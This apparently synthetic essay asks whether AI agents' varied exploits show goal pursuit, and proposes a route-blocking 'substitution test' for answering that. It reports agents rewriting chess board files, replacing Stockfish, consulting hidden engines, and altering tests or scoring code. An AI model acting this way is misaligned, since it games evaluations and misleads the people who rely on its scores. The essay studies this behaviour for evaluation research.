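# Equifinality and the varied exploits of AI agents in chess and benchmark tasks

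## The behaviour in question and the terms needed to discuss it

By early 2025, the press had reported on experiments by Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems. Palisade told several AI agents to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Some of the agents tried to win by manipulating the computer running the game. Klein, in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, describes agents that overwrote the stored position of the pieces and agents that replaced Stockfish in the game's code.

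In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described similar conduct on tasks in software development and AI research engineering. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that agents raised their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code, or by obtaining an answer that the scoring code kept for comparison.

The agents' exploits differ, but they lead to the same few outcomes, such as a recorded win or a high score. Psychologists and philosophers call reaching one end by different means equifinality, and they have long taken it as a sign that an animal or person is pursuing a goal. It is an open question whether the agents' varied exploits are also a sign of goal pursuit. The main rival explanation is that the wording of the task and the layout of the computer led the agent to each exploit.

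Newer agents still behave like this. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in tasks ranging from mathematics to board games and found that current agents often took them. On matched tasks, older models found fewer of the opportunities and were less likely to use the ones they found.

### Agents and the loop they run in

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out the commands it writes and returns the results to it. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about agents that act in the physical world, describes the basic loop. On each turn, the software gathers the model's input, the model picks an action, and the software executes that action and adds the result to the record the model reads on the next turn. The task ends when the model replies without naming an action. Coding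 agents run on the same loop.

Engineers call the surrounding software a harness or scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters because Phan and colleagues found that the same model could cheat far more often in one harness than in another.

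*Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that Palisade gave the agents in its chess experiments access to a shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer, so that they could enter their moves. Shell commands can also list, read and rewrite files. The position of the pieces was stored in a text file, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*. An agent that could play could therefore also edit the board. A possibility for action that a situation offers, such as this one, is called an affordance.

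The loop also lets an agent change course. If a command fails, the error message goes into the record, and the agent can take account of it in choosing its next action. A model that answers once can show variety only across attempts, but an agent can try several things within a single attempt, and the order in which it tries them is also evidence.

Several of the agents in these studies run on reasoning models, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out reasoning before they answer or act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such systems generate and compare several answers in this written "chain of thought" before settling on a final one, and they became mainstream during 2025. They appeal to researchers because the written reasoning can be read. In *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, the security writer Bruce Schneier excerpts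 a press account in which the chess agent o1-preview, in a losing position, wrote that it needed to change its approach completely and went back over the wording of its task.

An agent's written reasoning is evidence about why it acted, but it has to be weighed against what the agent did. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) caution that researchers dispute whether written reasoning reports the process that produces the action. They cite experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer, but its written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint.

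### What training rewards and what a grader checks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The algorithm uses only the score, which is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the examples of user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing tests as a stand-in for working code.

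The same difficulty arises with animals. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler. It began hiding the litter in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces, which earned it more fish. The anecdote doesn't show whether the dolphin understood that tearing up the litter would earn more fish, or had once torn off a piece, received a fish, and kept doing it.

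*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains how the same thing can happen when developers train agents to repair software. The developers take a bug that has already been fixed in a public project, restore the code to its state before the fix, and describe the problem to the agent. When the agent finishes, they run tests it has not seen and base the reward on the results. The agent might fix the bug, or it might tamper with the tests, write code that recognises particular test inputs, or make the program stop early and signal success. If any of these exploits gets past the tests, training reinforces it just as it would a real fix.

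A grader is the procedure that scores an agent's work. Anthropic's guide distinguishes between code, language model, and human graders. Any of them may examine the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent did, or the outcome, which is the state in which the agent left its environment. The guide says it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer had not thought of. But a grader that checks only the final state gives a forged win the same mark as an earned one, so the guide also tells testers to make their graders hard to bypass.

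The grader's location matters a great deal because scoring code often runs on the machine that the agent is using. An exam candidate, by contrast, can't reach an examiner who marks scripts in another building. In some of METR's tasks the agent could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to notice and to get round.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of the wider phenomenon, defining it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A student who copies a classmate's homework is one example. Another is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block over instead. In a boat-racing game,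 an agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly without finishing the race.

These older programs had no information about what people wanted from them. A modern language model can usually state what the user wants, and can often state that a given shortcut goes against it. METR draws this contrast with the boat in particular, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented. Misunderstanding is therefore a weaker explanation than it used to be, though METR allows that a model may treat some tasks as a kind of game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

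People use the second term, reward hacking, loosely. The Alignment Forum's *Reward hacking* entry treats it as another name for specification gaming, and METR uses it for any way a model cheats on a task. A narrower sense is more useful for comparing exploits, in which reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at the score or the scoring process, as when an agent rewrites the code that marks its work. Overwriting a chess position is specification gaming but not reward hacking in this sense, because it is aimed at the game. An exploit is a single act of either kind.

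Not every surprising solution is an exploit, and the same act can be an exploit in one setting but not in another. Krakovna and colleagues compare the overturned block with the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which was just as unexpected but legitimate. They doubt that there is an objective way to tell the two kinds of case apart. For Phan and colleagues, the distinction depends on what the person setting the task could reasonably expect. Consulting a published proof may be fine when answering an ordinary request but cheating in an interview. Anthropic reports a case in which a model booking a flight found a loophole in the airline policy it had to follow. The model failed the test as written, but its solution was better for the user.

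The chess instruction leaves some room for this kind of argument. David Joerg of Chess.com, whom Klein quotes, thought the agents were "just extremely literal" and that people who want a program to play by the rules must tell it what the rules are. On that view, the instructions are at fault when an agent edits the board, because the agent did as it was told.

The word "reward" can also mislead, because nobody is training the model during an evaluation and a high score brings it nothing. METR acknowledges this in a footnote to its own use of the term. It reasons that the model learned in training to cheat for higher reward, and that the habit carried over because the evaluations presumably resemble the training tasks, though METR does not demonstrate this resemblance. An agent's behaviour under evaluation is thus at most evidence of what training taught it. The same holds for the chess agents,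 which gained nothing by winning. Saying that such an agent pursues a high score is therefore a claim about how its behaviour is organised.

### Two answers, and what a patch would do

One explanation for the varied exploits is that the agent is pursuing a goal, either a recorded win or a high score, and takes whatever route it can find. On this view, the exploits vary because the agent adapts its methods to the circumstances.

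The other answer is that the exploits vary because the circumstances do. An agent may respond to a prompt suggesting that ordinary play is hopeless, or to an accessible file with an inviting name, without any single end behind the different exploits. Palisade's researchers gave this some support when they suggested, according to The Decoder, that calling the opponent "powerful" in the prompt was enough to make o1-preview manipulate files. METR likewise wondered whether a visible scoring function "primes" a model to think of attacking it. Cheating also fell sharply when Phan and colleagues reworded one sentence of a chess prompt to ask agents to demonstrate their ability with other players rather than to beat the best chess algorithms.

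Summerfield and colleagues give a historical reason to take cues seriously. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee he was trying to teach sign language, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs.

The same observations can often be interpreted in two ways. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) moved the chess experiment to noughts and crosses, and its models edited the stored board, attempted to change the rules, or attempted to weaken the opposing player. This looks like several routes to one end, but the environment also held separate files for the board, the rules and the opponent, so there was a file for each exploit.

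Which answer is right matters to the people who build and test agents, because they usually respond to an exploit by patching it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how the model's developers audited and corrected their training environments throughout the run, closing leaks such as a copy of the real fix left in a project's version history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how its developers set a dedicated agent to look for exploits, closed the ones it found, and repeated the search until it found no more. Changing an environment so that known exploits no longer work is called hardening. METR favours patching over punishing the model because punishment may teach it to cheat in ways that are harder to see.

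If an agent merely responds to a visible loophole, removing the loophole should stop the behaviour. Developers could close such loopholes one by one, or reword the prompt, and expect some progress. If the agent is pursuing an end, it will still have that end after a patch closes one route, and it should try another. Developers would then have to close routes they had not thought of or change what training had taught the agent. Rogero maintains that agents often do escalate when one way of cheating is blocked.

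The behaviour may also be a fixed habit left over from training. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), nostalgebraist separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and imagines an agent whose training environments all shared one weakness. In other environments, the agent keeps trying the trick that worked in training, long after it has stopped working. An agent flexibly pursuing reward would notice the failure and try something different.

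If an agent switches exploits after a patch, that alone does not show that it is pursuing a high score, because an agent that only responds to what is in view will also switch if a second loophole is in view. Nor does a return to honest work rule out that goal, since honest work may have become the easiest way to get a high score. Stronger evidence for the goal is an agent that loses its preferred route and then finds another that nothing in the prompt or the environment had pointed out.

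## What equifinality means and when it is evidence of a goal

The word "equifinality" comes from embryology, where it named a puzzle about sea urchins. Psychologists reached much the same idea by watching animals and people get around obstacles, which they took as a sign of purpose. The biologist who made the word well known argued that equifinality could occur without any purpose.

### Sea urchins and open systems

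In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo. Each cell grew into a complete larva, which contradicted earlier experiments on frogs, according to the historical study *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy*. Conversely, two whole eggs fused together grew into one normal animal. Driesch decided that no machine could work this way, since cutting a machine in half doesn't produce two working machines. He concluded that a soul-like factor with foresight of the finished animal must steer the embryo, which is a form of vitalism.

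In *General System Theory*, the Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1968) gave a less mysterious explanation. He defined equifinality as reaching the same final state "from different initial conditions and in different ways". A closed system, isolated from its surroundings, can't do this. If a chemist seals different amounts of the reactants in a vessel, the final concentrations will differ too. But an organism is an open system, constantly taking in and giving off matter, and von Bertalanffy showed that an open system must show equifinality if it settles into a steady state. The development of Driesch's urchins is therefore consistent with the laws of physics.

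An equation for animal growth makes the point more exactly. Let l be an animal's length at time t, l₀ its starting length, l* its final length and k a constant. Then

l = l* − (l* − l₀)e^(−kt)

The final length appears on the right-hand side, as if the animal's future size were pulling it along. But this equation is only the solution of another one:

dl/dt = E − kl

Here E is the rate at which the body builds itself up and kl is the rate at which it breaks itself down. Growth stops when the two are equal, at l* = E/k. Suppose E is 2 cm a month and k is 0.1 per month. An animal that starts at 5 cm and one that starts at 10 cm will both approach 20 cm, and neither needs an internal representation of that length. The two equations describe the same process, although only the first includes the final length.

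Von Bertalanffy listed equifinality separately from what he called "true finality or purposiveness", in which foresight of a goal directs what someone does. He thought true purposiveness was characteristic of human beings and linked to language and concepts, and he blamed much confusion in biology on people who conflated the two. By his classification, an agent that reaches a recorded win in several ways has not yet shown that a recorded win is its goal. He did think equifinality separated organisms from physical devices, but Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality* notes that computer models of such behaviour have since made that distinction less clear.

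### Filings, frogs and people

In 1890 the psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology*, compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against it forever instead of going round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way past. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", James wrote, and the path can change without limit.

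James repeated the comparison with air bubbles and a frog, both rising through water towards the surface. A jar of water turned upside down above them traps the bubbles, but the frog explores until it swims back down, temporarily moving away from the air, and gets out under the rim. James adopted the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them as his criterion for whether a mind is present.

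He also reported an experiment close to the one AI researchers need. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often wipe the knee with the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism wouldn't do this. When one barrel of a double-barrelled shotgun is empty, its trigger doesn't fire the other barrel instead. If the acid simply triggered the right leg, the stump should wave uselessly, as it sometimes did.

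James declined to say whether their conclusion was right. The case is awkward because the frog had no brain, so either a spinal cord can pursue goals or something much simpler than a goal can make an animal switch means.

The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* reproduces a fuller list of the marks of goal-directed activity, drawn up by the biologist E. S. Russell. Such activity usually persists until it reaches the goal, other methods may replace one that fails, and the end-state is more constant than the method. Action also normally stops once the goal is reached, which is simple to check in an AI agent. An agent whose goal is a recorded win should leave the remaining files alone once it has one.

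The psychologist Fritz Heider brought equifinality into the study of how people understand one another. In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), he separated personal causality, in which someone brings about a result intentionally, from impersonal causality, which covers everything else. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, stress that he was distinguishing intended from unintended results, although later researchers often thought he was distinguishing a person's traits from the situation. When the causality is impersonal, different circumstances lead to different results, but a person who intends a result adjusts to the circumstances, so the result changes much less. For example, a falling branch will miss a woman who steps aside, but a man who means to hit her with a stick will adjust his aim.

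For Heider, equifinality was the mark of personal causation. In his view, as *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* (Pohl, Nikolovska et al., 2026) summarizes it, people see an action as intentional when its means are flexible and as motivated when it persists. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* reviews a practical reason for intentional action to look like this. People never know all the circumstances that might upset their plans, so they do well to act in ways that make the outcome depend less on those circumstances.

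Philosophers of science tried to describe the same marks without mentioning minds. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite used the word "plasticity" for a system's ability to reach a goal in different circumstances by acting in different ways. Ernest Nagel, in lectures published in 1977, paired plasticity with persistence, meaning that the system keeps moving towards its goal by compensating for disturbances.

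Heider was describing how people recognise purpose, and people can be wrong about it. Pohl and colleagues showed 80 volunteers short films of two small robots driving among white cubes. One robot always stopped between the two cubes that were closest together, and the other always stopped beside one of the outlying cubes. The volunteers rated the first robot higher for agency, capacity to have experiences and ability to learn, although the films had been designed to differ only in where the robots stopped. A person was driving both robots by remote control, so any goal belonged to the driver. Nothing blocked the first robot's way, so it never had to find another route. An observer's strong impression that an agent "wants" to win is therefore very weak evidence that it has that goal.

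### The marble in the bowl

Psych Web's *Equifinality* illustrates the idea with a marble dropped into a round-bottomed bowl. The marble takes a different path each time, depending on where and how it falls, but always comes to rest at the lowest point. This fits the bare definition, with one end, many starting points and many paths. The marble also has a kind of persistence, since it rolls back if someone nudges it. But it has no goal, so fitting the bare definition can't be enough to show that something has one.

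If a ridge is glued across one side of the bowl, a marble released above it rolls down to the ridge and stays there. It would have to go up before it could go down again, and gravity only pulls it down. The marble's path varies between drops because its starting point varies, not because an earlier path failed.

Equifinality is therefore evidence of a goal only if **the route changes because the old one no longer leads to the end**. The frog under the jar and Romeo at the wall meet this condition, but the marble, the filings and the growing animal in von Bertalanffy's equation do not.

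Even babies seem to use something like this condition. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reviews experiments in which nine-month-olds watched an animated ball jump over a barrier to reach another ball. The infants treated reaching the other ball as its goal when the barrier made the jump a sensible way to get there. Other studies in the review suggest that infants may not see a goal at all when a movement is needlessly roundabout.

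The word "because" in the condition means that the agent would have kept to the old route if it had still worked, and that the route's failure, rather than something else that happened at the same time, caused the change. Suppose an agent stops editing the chess position just as a new file appears in its directory. It may have switched because the edit failed or because it noticed the new file, and watching it once won't show which.

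Nagel dealt with cases like the marble differently, by requiring the disturbance and the response to be independent of each other. Moving a marble up the side of a bowl determines the force that pulls it back. In an animal that keeps warm by shivering, getting cold and shivering are separate processes, so the animal could get cold without shivering.

A thermostat is a harder case than a marble. It keeps a house at one temperature in all weather by running the furnace longer on cold days. It uses a single means in varying amounts, and if the furnace breaks, it has no other way to heat the house. But an engineer could wire in a second heater that comes on when the furnace fails. The device would then change its route because the old one no longer led to the end, as the condition requires, yet most people would still say the goal was the engineer's. The added condition excludes marbles but not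 devices with a built-in fallback, so when an agent meets it, we still have to ask where the fallback came from.

Whether an agent shows equifinality also depends on what counts as a different route. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, pointed out that an act such as greeting a friend can take an endless variety of physical forms, as *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* recounts. Similarly, an agent could overwrite a stored chess position with any of a dozen commands. These commands are all one route because they act on the same thing, the position. Replacing the opponent's program is a different route because it acts on something else. If researchers counted every command as a separate route, almost any agent would show equifinality.

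### Five kinds of variety

An observation is evidence of a goal to the extent that it is more likely if the agent has the goal than if it doesn't. Researchers have reported several kinds of variety in agents' exploits, and some are much stronger evidence of a goal than others.

Varied exploits are the weakest evidence of a goal when each comes from a different model. Suppose one model edits the chess position and another replaces the engine. Two models with one fixed habit each would do the same. A list of exploits collected from several models therefore doesn't show that any one of them could have taken more than one route.

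Variety between tasks is slightly better evidence of a goal, because the model stays the same. It might alter the scoring code in one task and copy a stored answer in another. But the tasks contain different files and use different wording, and each may make a different exploit available. The model's methods could therefore vary even if it had no goal that carried over from task to task.

If the same model uses different exploits in repeated runs of one task, the task can't be the reason. The variation could still be due to chance, because the software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can lead to a large one later. Still, the variation shows that the model has more than one route available. Researchers can also use the repeated runs to measure how often the model takes each route when all of them are open, which they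 need to know for the stronger test below.

Sometimes an agent tries one exploit, gets an error message and tries another in the same run. Unlike in the earlier cases, the agent here changes its method after a route is blocked, as the frog under the jar did. But there is nothing to compare this with, because the run usually ends when the first exploit succeeds, and we don't see what the agent would have tried next. The agent may have been working through a list and would have moved on even if the first exploit had worked, or the error message may have contained the name of the file it attacked next.

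The strongest evidence comes from closing a route deliberately. An experimenter runs the same task many times, leaving the agent's favourite route open in a randomly chosen half of the runs and closing it in the rest. If the agent uses another route more often when its favourite is closed, the closure caused the increase. The amputation of the frog's foot was an experiment of this kind, called a substitution test here.

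### The substitution test

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that when no route is blocked, an agent reaches its apparent goal by editing the stored position (route A) in 60% of runs and by replacing the opponent (route B) in 20%, and fails in the other 20%. The experimenter then blocks route A.

If the agent has a fixed habit, the 60% of runs that would have used route A still try it and now fail, so success by route B stays at about 20%. If the agent is pursuing the goal and can always find the other route, those 60% switch to route B, and success by route B rises to about 80%.

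Real results will probably fall somewhere between the two, so it helps to have a single figure:

share substituted = (new B rate − 20) / 60

The numerator is the increase in successes by route B, in percentage points, and the denominator is the percentage of runs that lost their route. A new B rate of 20% gives a share of 0, a rate of 50% gives 0.5, and a rate of 80% gives 1. The share is negative if the agent wastes so much time on route A that it uses route B less than before. It exceeds 1 if runs that used to fail now succeed, which would suggest that closing route A drew the agent's attention to route B.

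The substitute route may also be honest work in many programming tasks, though hardly ever in games against Stockfish. The top line therefore has to include any increase in honest successes.

A few striking transcripts can show that substitution happens, but measuring how often it happens takes many runs. With 20 runs in each condition, a measured share of 0.5 is compatible with a true value almost anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100, the range narrows to roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

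A low share doesn't prove that the agent has no goal. It may be pursuing the win but unable to find another way to get it. The experimenter can check this by asking the agent, in separate runs, to use route B. If the agent can use route B when asked but never does when route A is closed, a fixed habit becomes the more likely explanation.

A high share is open to a different objection, because an agent that kept trying things blindly would also get one. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine on this principle, the homeostat, which von Bertalanffy describes. When one of its variables passed a critical value, the homeostat switched to a new way of behaving, and it kept switching until it reached one that held its variables within their critical values. It had no means of predicting which one would work.

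Suppose that an agent does nothing useful in 20% of runs. In the others it picks route A three times out of four and route B one time out of four, and it picks again, with no memory of what it has tried, until something works. With both routes open its first pick always works, so it succeeds by route A in 60% of runs and by route B in 20%, exactly like the agent in the example. The difference from a fixed habit appears only when the experimenter closes route A:

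| Agent | Success by route B with A closed | Share substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | 20% | 0 |
| Blind retrying, up to 2 attempts | 35% | 0.25 |
| Blind retrying, up to 5 attempts | 61% | 0.68 |
| Blind retrying, up to 10 attempts | 75% | 0.92 |
| Full substitution | 80% | 1 |

Given ten attempts, a blind agent is almost indistinguishable from one that understands what it is doing. Language model agents can often make far more than ten attempts in a run, which is a serious problem for the test.

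Limiting the number of attempts helps distinguish an agent with a goal from one that chooses blindly. An agent that tries route A, sees it fail and goes straight to route B needs two attempts, and at two attempts the blind agent's share is only 0.25. But agents keep a record of their failures, and an agent that chose blindly but avoided repeating itself would also go from A to B in two attempts if those were the only routes.

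The experimenter therefore has to add decoys, which are actions the agent could easily take that wouldn't bring about the end. Developmental psychologists met the same problem in infants, who learn at about seven to nine months to pull a string to get a toy out of reach. As *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* explains, the infant might have learned only to pull when it sees a string, with no notion of a goal. So researchers offer several strings, with only one attached to the toy. Young infants find this version very hard.

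The equivalent for an agent would be a directory with, say, nine editable files, only one of which affects the result. An agent that remembers its failures but chooses at random would pick that file on its next attempt one time in nine, a share of about 0.11. A much higher share would mean that the file's connection to the result, or some cue correlated with that connection, was guiding the choice.

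Another useful control, which takes little extra work, is to close a route that the agent never uses and check that its use of route B stays at 20%. If it rises, then tampering with the environment was enough to change the agent's behaviour, and the loss of route A may not be what caused the change seen after closing that route.

### The argument in premises

The case for treating the varied exploits as evidence of a goal can now be stated in three premises:

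1. The same agent reaches the same end by different routes.
2. The variation tracks which routes lead to the end, and is not just noise or a response to cues.
3. The best explanation of this is that a representation of the end, meaning something inside the agent that stands for it, guides the choice of route.

If all three hold, the exploits are evidence of the goal the agent is pursuing, which Heider distinguished from the reason for pursuing it. An agent could pursue a recorded win because it was instructed to or because training had rewarded winning, and its choice of routes might look the same in both cases.

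Premise 1 is the easiest to establish, but also the easiest to mistakenly think one has established. The main objection is that the agent and the end may be the same only in how researchers describe them. If researchers pool the exploits of five models and call them "the agent", that agent will seem to take different routes even if each model takes only one. Similarly, a run that edits the position and a run that replaces the opponent both end with a recorded win, but both also end with an instruction carried out, and it is hard to identify which of these the agent is after. Researchers can address the first problem by reporting results for each model separately and fixing in advance what counts as a route, but counting routes is not enough to identify the end the agent is pursuing.

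The objection to premise 2 is that the agent may be responding to cues rather than pursuing a goal. Even a substitution test can fail to rule this out, because closing route A may leave route B as the most noticeable thing in the directory. Decoys help only if they are at least as noticeable as the real route. The strongest evidence against the cue explanation would be an agent that ignored a file with an inviting name and no effect, and used a dull one that decided the game.

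Premise 3 is the weakest of the three. Even if an agent's choices track what works, it may have learned a set of fallbacks, in which it replaces the opponent if editing the position fails, and looks for a stored answer if that fails too. Reinforcement learning could instil such a sequence by rewarding each step in the situations where it worked, just as the engineer wired in the second heater. The headless frog is a reason for caution here, as is Driesch's mistake of inferring foresight from an embryo that reached its end state by an unusual route.

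The usual reply is that a fallback works only in situations that training has prepared the agent for. If an agent keeps finding routes that it can't have met before, explaining its behaviour takes more and more separate rules, and a single representation of the goal becomes the simpler explanation. This reply is good for frogs but less secure for language models, which have learned from so much text about computers that an experimenter can seldom be sure a route is new to them.

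Language models make another test possible. An agent told to beat Stockfish has a description of the desired outcome in its input, so the only dispute is whether that description guides its choice of method. An experimenter can test this by changing the instruction and leaving every file the same. An agent told to lose to Stockfish has no need to replace the engine with a weaker one or give itself a winning position. If it did so anyway, the files would explain its behaviour better than the goal would.

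## Chess: altering the position or the opponent to win

Palisade Research gave each agent the task of winning a chess game as Black against Stockfish, which none of the models could beat by honest play. The agents played from a command line that also gave them access to the game's files. According to TIME, which had access to the study before Palisade published it on 19 February 2025, the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models. They also gave the agents a scratchpad, a text box for writing out their thinking before each move.

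### What the agents changed

Some agents rewrote the file that stored the position. An agent could give itself an overwhelming advantage this way, and Stockfish would then resign. Klein puts the threshold for resignation at a deficit of 500 centipawns, equivalent to five pawns. A resignation counted as a win, so the agent didn't need to deliver checkmate.

Others replaced their opponent, Stockfish, with something else in the game's code, which Klein presumes was a much weaker engine. The agent would still have to play the game, but against an opponent it might beat.

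A few agents used a second copy of Stockfish to help them play, much as people cheat at online chess. This changes neither the position nor the opponent, and it is a poor way to win because two copies of the same engine usually draw.

Morris describes the exploits a little differently, as using Stockfish to choose moves and overwriting the "game scripts". "Game scripts" could mean the program that runs the game, the code that calls the engine or, loosely, the stored position. Overwriting them may be a separate route or another name for one already listed, so counting each description in press reports separately could overstate the number of routes.

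Editing the position didn't always produce a winning one. Klein examined an example from the study in which only the two kings and a black queen remained. The queen stood unprotected beside the white king, which could take it and draw. Klein suggested that the agents were content to draw rather than lose, or that they somehow made White play a different move. They may also have misjudged the position, since language models were poor at chess. If some agents would settle for a draw, their goal was to avoid losing rather than to win, and borrowing Stockfish's moves would be a sensible way to achieve it.

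Palisade also asked language models how they would beat a chess engine. Klein quotes three answers: using a local engine or library to find good moves, patching the game script to force a win, and starting a copy of Stockfish to supply moves. The models could therefore name several exploits without first exploring the game's files. None of the answers specifically mentions the stored position, which was the most common target in practice for at least one model, o3. Agents may have chosen that target only after seeing the file, but three quoted answers are very weak evidence for this.

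### How often they tried

TIME reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. None of the other five models tried without hints from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only with hints, and o1 and o3-mini, two newer OpenAI reasoning models, did not hack at all. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials.

Palisade's executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, told TIME to treat these numbers as approximate, because developers change their models without announcing it. The rate for o1-preview seems to have changed. The Decoder had earlier reported that o1-preview manipulated the game's files in all five of Palisade's first test runs. At a constant rate of 37%, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, said that Palisade left out the higher early rates because they later dropped, possibly after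 OpenAI tightened the model's guardrails. Volkov also thought the study underestimated R1's success, because heavy demand had made the service unstable and R1 got less time to think.

Later in 2025, another group of researchers adapted the experiment, keeping Palisade's harness and original prompt. By default, they gave each agent 20 steps, or turns of the agent loop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each run using Palisade's judging instructions, and the researchers grouped its verdicts into three outcomes. A run was a "hack" if the agent at least attempted one, "unclear" if it only planned or hinted at one, and "none" if it did not consider hacking.

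The table gives their results with the original prompt, next to the rates they attribute to Palisade.

| Model | Palisade: hack | Adaptation: hack | Adaptation: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88% | 72% | 10% |
| o1-preview | 36% | 16% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | almost none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | almost none |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0% | almost none |

The ranking is the same in both experiments, which is some evidence that the behaviour is real. The later OpenAI model o3 showed this behaviour more often than o1 and o3-mini did.

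The adaptation's hacking rate for o1-preview is less than half of Palisade's. The adaptation used a different version of the model, which may fully explain the difference. The 20-step limit may also have stopped some runs before the agent acted on a plan. Counting the unclear runs as hacks raises the rates to 38% for o1-preview and 82% for o3, both fairly close to Palisade's. Opus 4 still never hacked when the researchers allowed it 100 steps.

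These figures measure how far an agent went, not what it changed, which limits their use for studying equifinality. If o3 edited the position in one run and replaced the engine in another, both would count as hacks. A rate of 72% could therefore reflect one route or several.

### What counts as a hack

The count also depends on how researchers define a hack. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often hacked the game, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. R1 did so in only 8%, which they think hardly justifies the word "often". They object mainly that Palisade also counted unexpected moves as hacks, reasoning that an agent making one deliberately might be trying to confuse the engine. They point out that the agent may just have played a bad move.

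This makes it very hard to count routes. If "confusing the engine" is a route, it is a new one, because it acts on the opponent's play without touching a file. If the agent blundered, the same move is honest chess and adds no route. The record of moves is the same in both cases. The agent's written reasoning might help to tell them apart, but it is an uncertain guide to why the agent acted.

If the 88% and 74% figures for o3 describe the same set of games, which is likely but not certain, then o3 tried to rewrite the board in about 84% of the games that Palisade counted as hacks. The remaining hacks, 14% of all games, include every other exploit and every odd move. o3 could have replaced the engine or borrowed its moves in all of these games, or board editing could have been its only exploit and the rest just bad play. For R1, the same comparison between TIME's 11% and the 8% for board edits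 leaves 3 percentage points.

The adaptation has a similar problem with what counts as an attempted hack. In one published example, from a variant with an added instruction, o3 wrote that it would look for loopholes in the game's program, and its last command only displayed that program. The judge classed the run as an attempted hack. Because the agent had not yet altered anything, the run is included in the number of hacks but doesn't fit any route.

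The biologist Carl Bergstrom objects to the word "cheating". In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes Bergstrom's view that the agent solved its task using "the moves available to it", which included rewriting the board. López and David Joerg of Chess.com both blame the instructions.

That is a fair point about blame, but it makes little difference to equifinality, because a way of winning counts whether or not it is legitimate. If Bergstrom is right, editing the position and replacing the engine are both permitted, and we can still ask whether one agent uses both and what makes it choose. Bergstrom already describes the edit as a means to the assigned task, but leaves open whether the agent would look for another means if that one failed.

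### Chess with newer models

Models several generations newer than those of early 2025 also exploit chess environments. In September 2026 Phan and colleagues reported a replication of a newer chess test, in which the agent plays Stockfish without being told the opponent's name. The agent can access a separate chess engine on the same machine, and using that engine to search for a move during the game counts as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cheated in 90% of 20 games and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%, though both rates depended heavily on how the prompt described the task.

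The common exploit in this test changed neither the position nor the opponent. The graders counted only requests to the engine, so the result doesn't show that newer models have become less likely to edit the board.

The board-game tasks in Phan and colleagues' benchmark remove one weakness of Palisade's design by starting the agent from a favourable position in chess or Go, so that it can win honestly. The prompt presents the opponent as another model's agent, but it is really Stockfish or the Go engine KataGo. The agent can't use a shell, but it can read and write files and send requests to other programs. All three of the 2025 exploits are therefore possible in some form: altering the game's files, altering the opponent's files or asking an engine for moves.

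Some agents nearly always tried to cheat, even when they could win honestly. Grok 4.7 did so in every game and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93%. The rate was 82% for GPT-6 Sol, 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 2% for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried, but DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in every one of the benchmark's creative writing and knowledge work tasks. A model's willingness to cheat in one kind of task therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will do in another.

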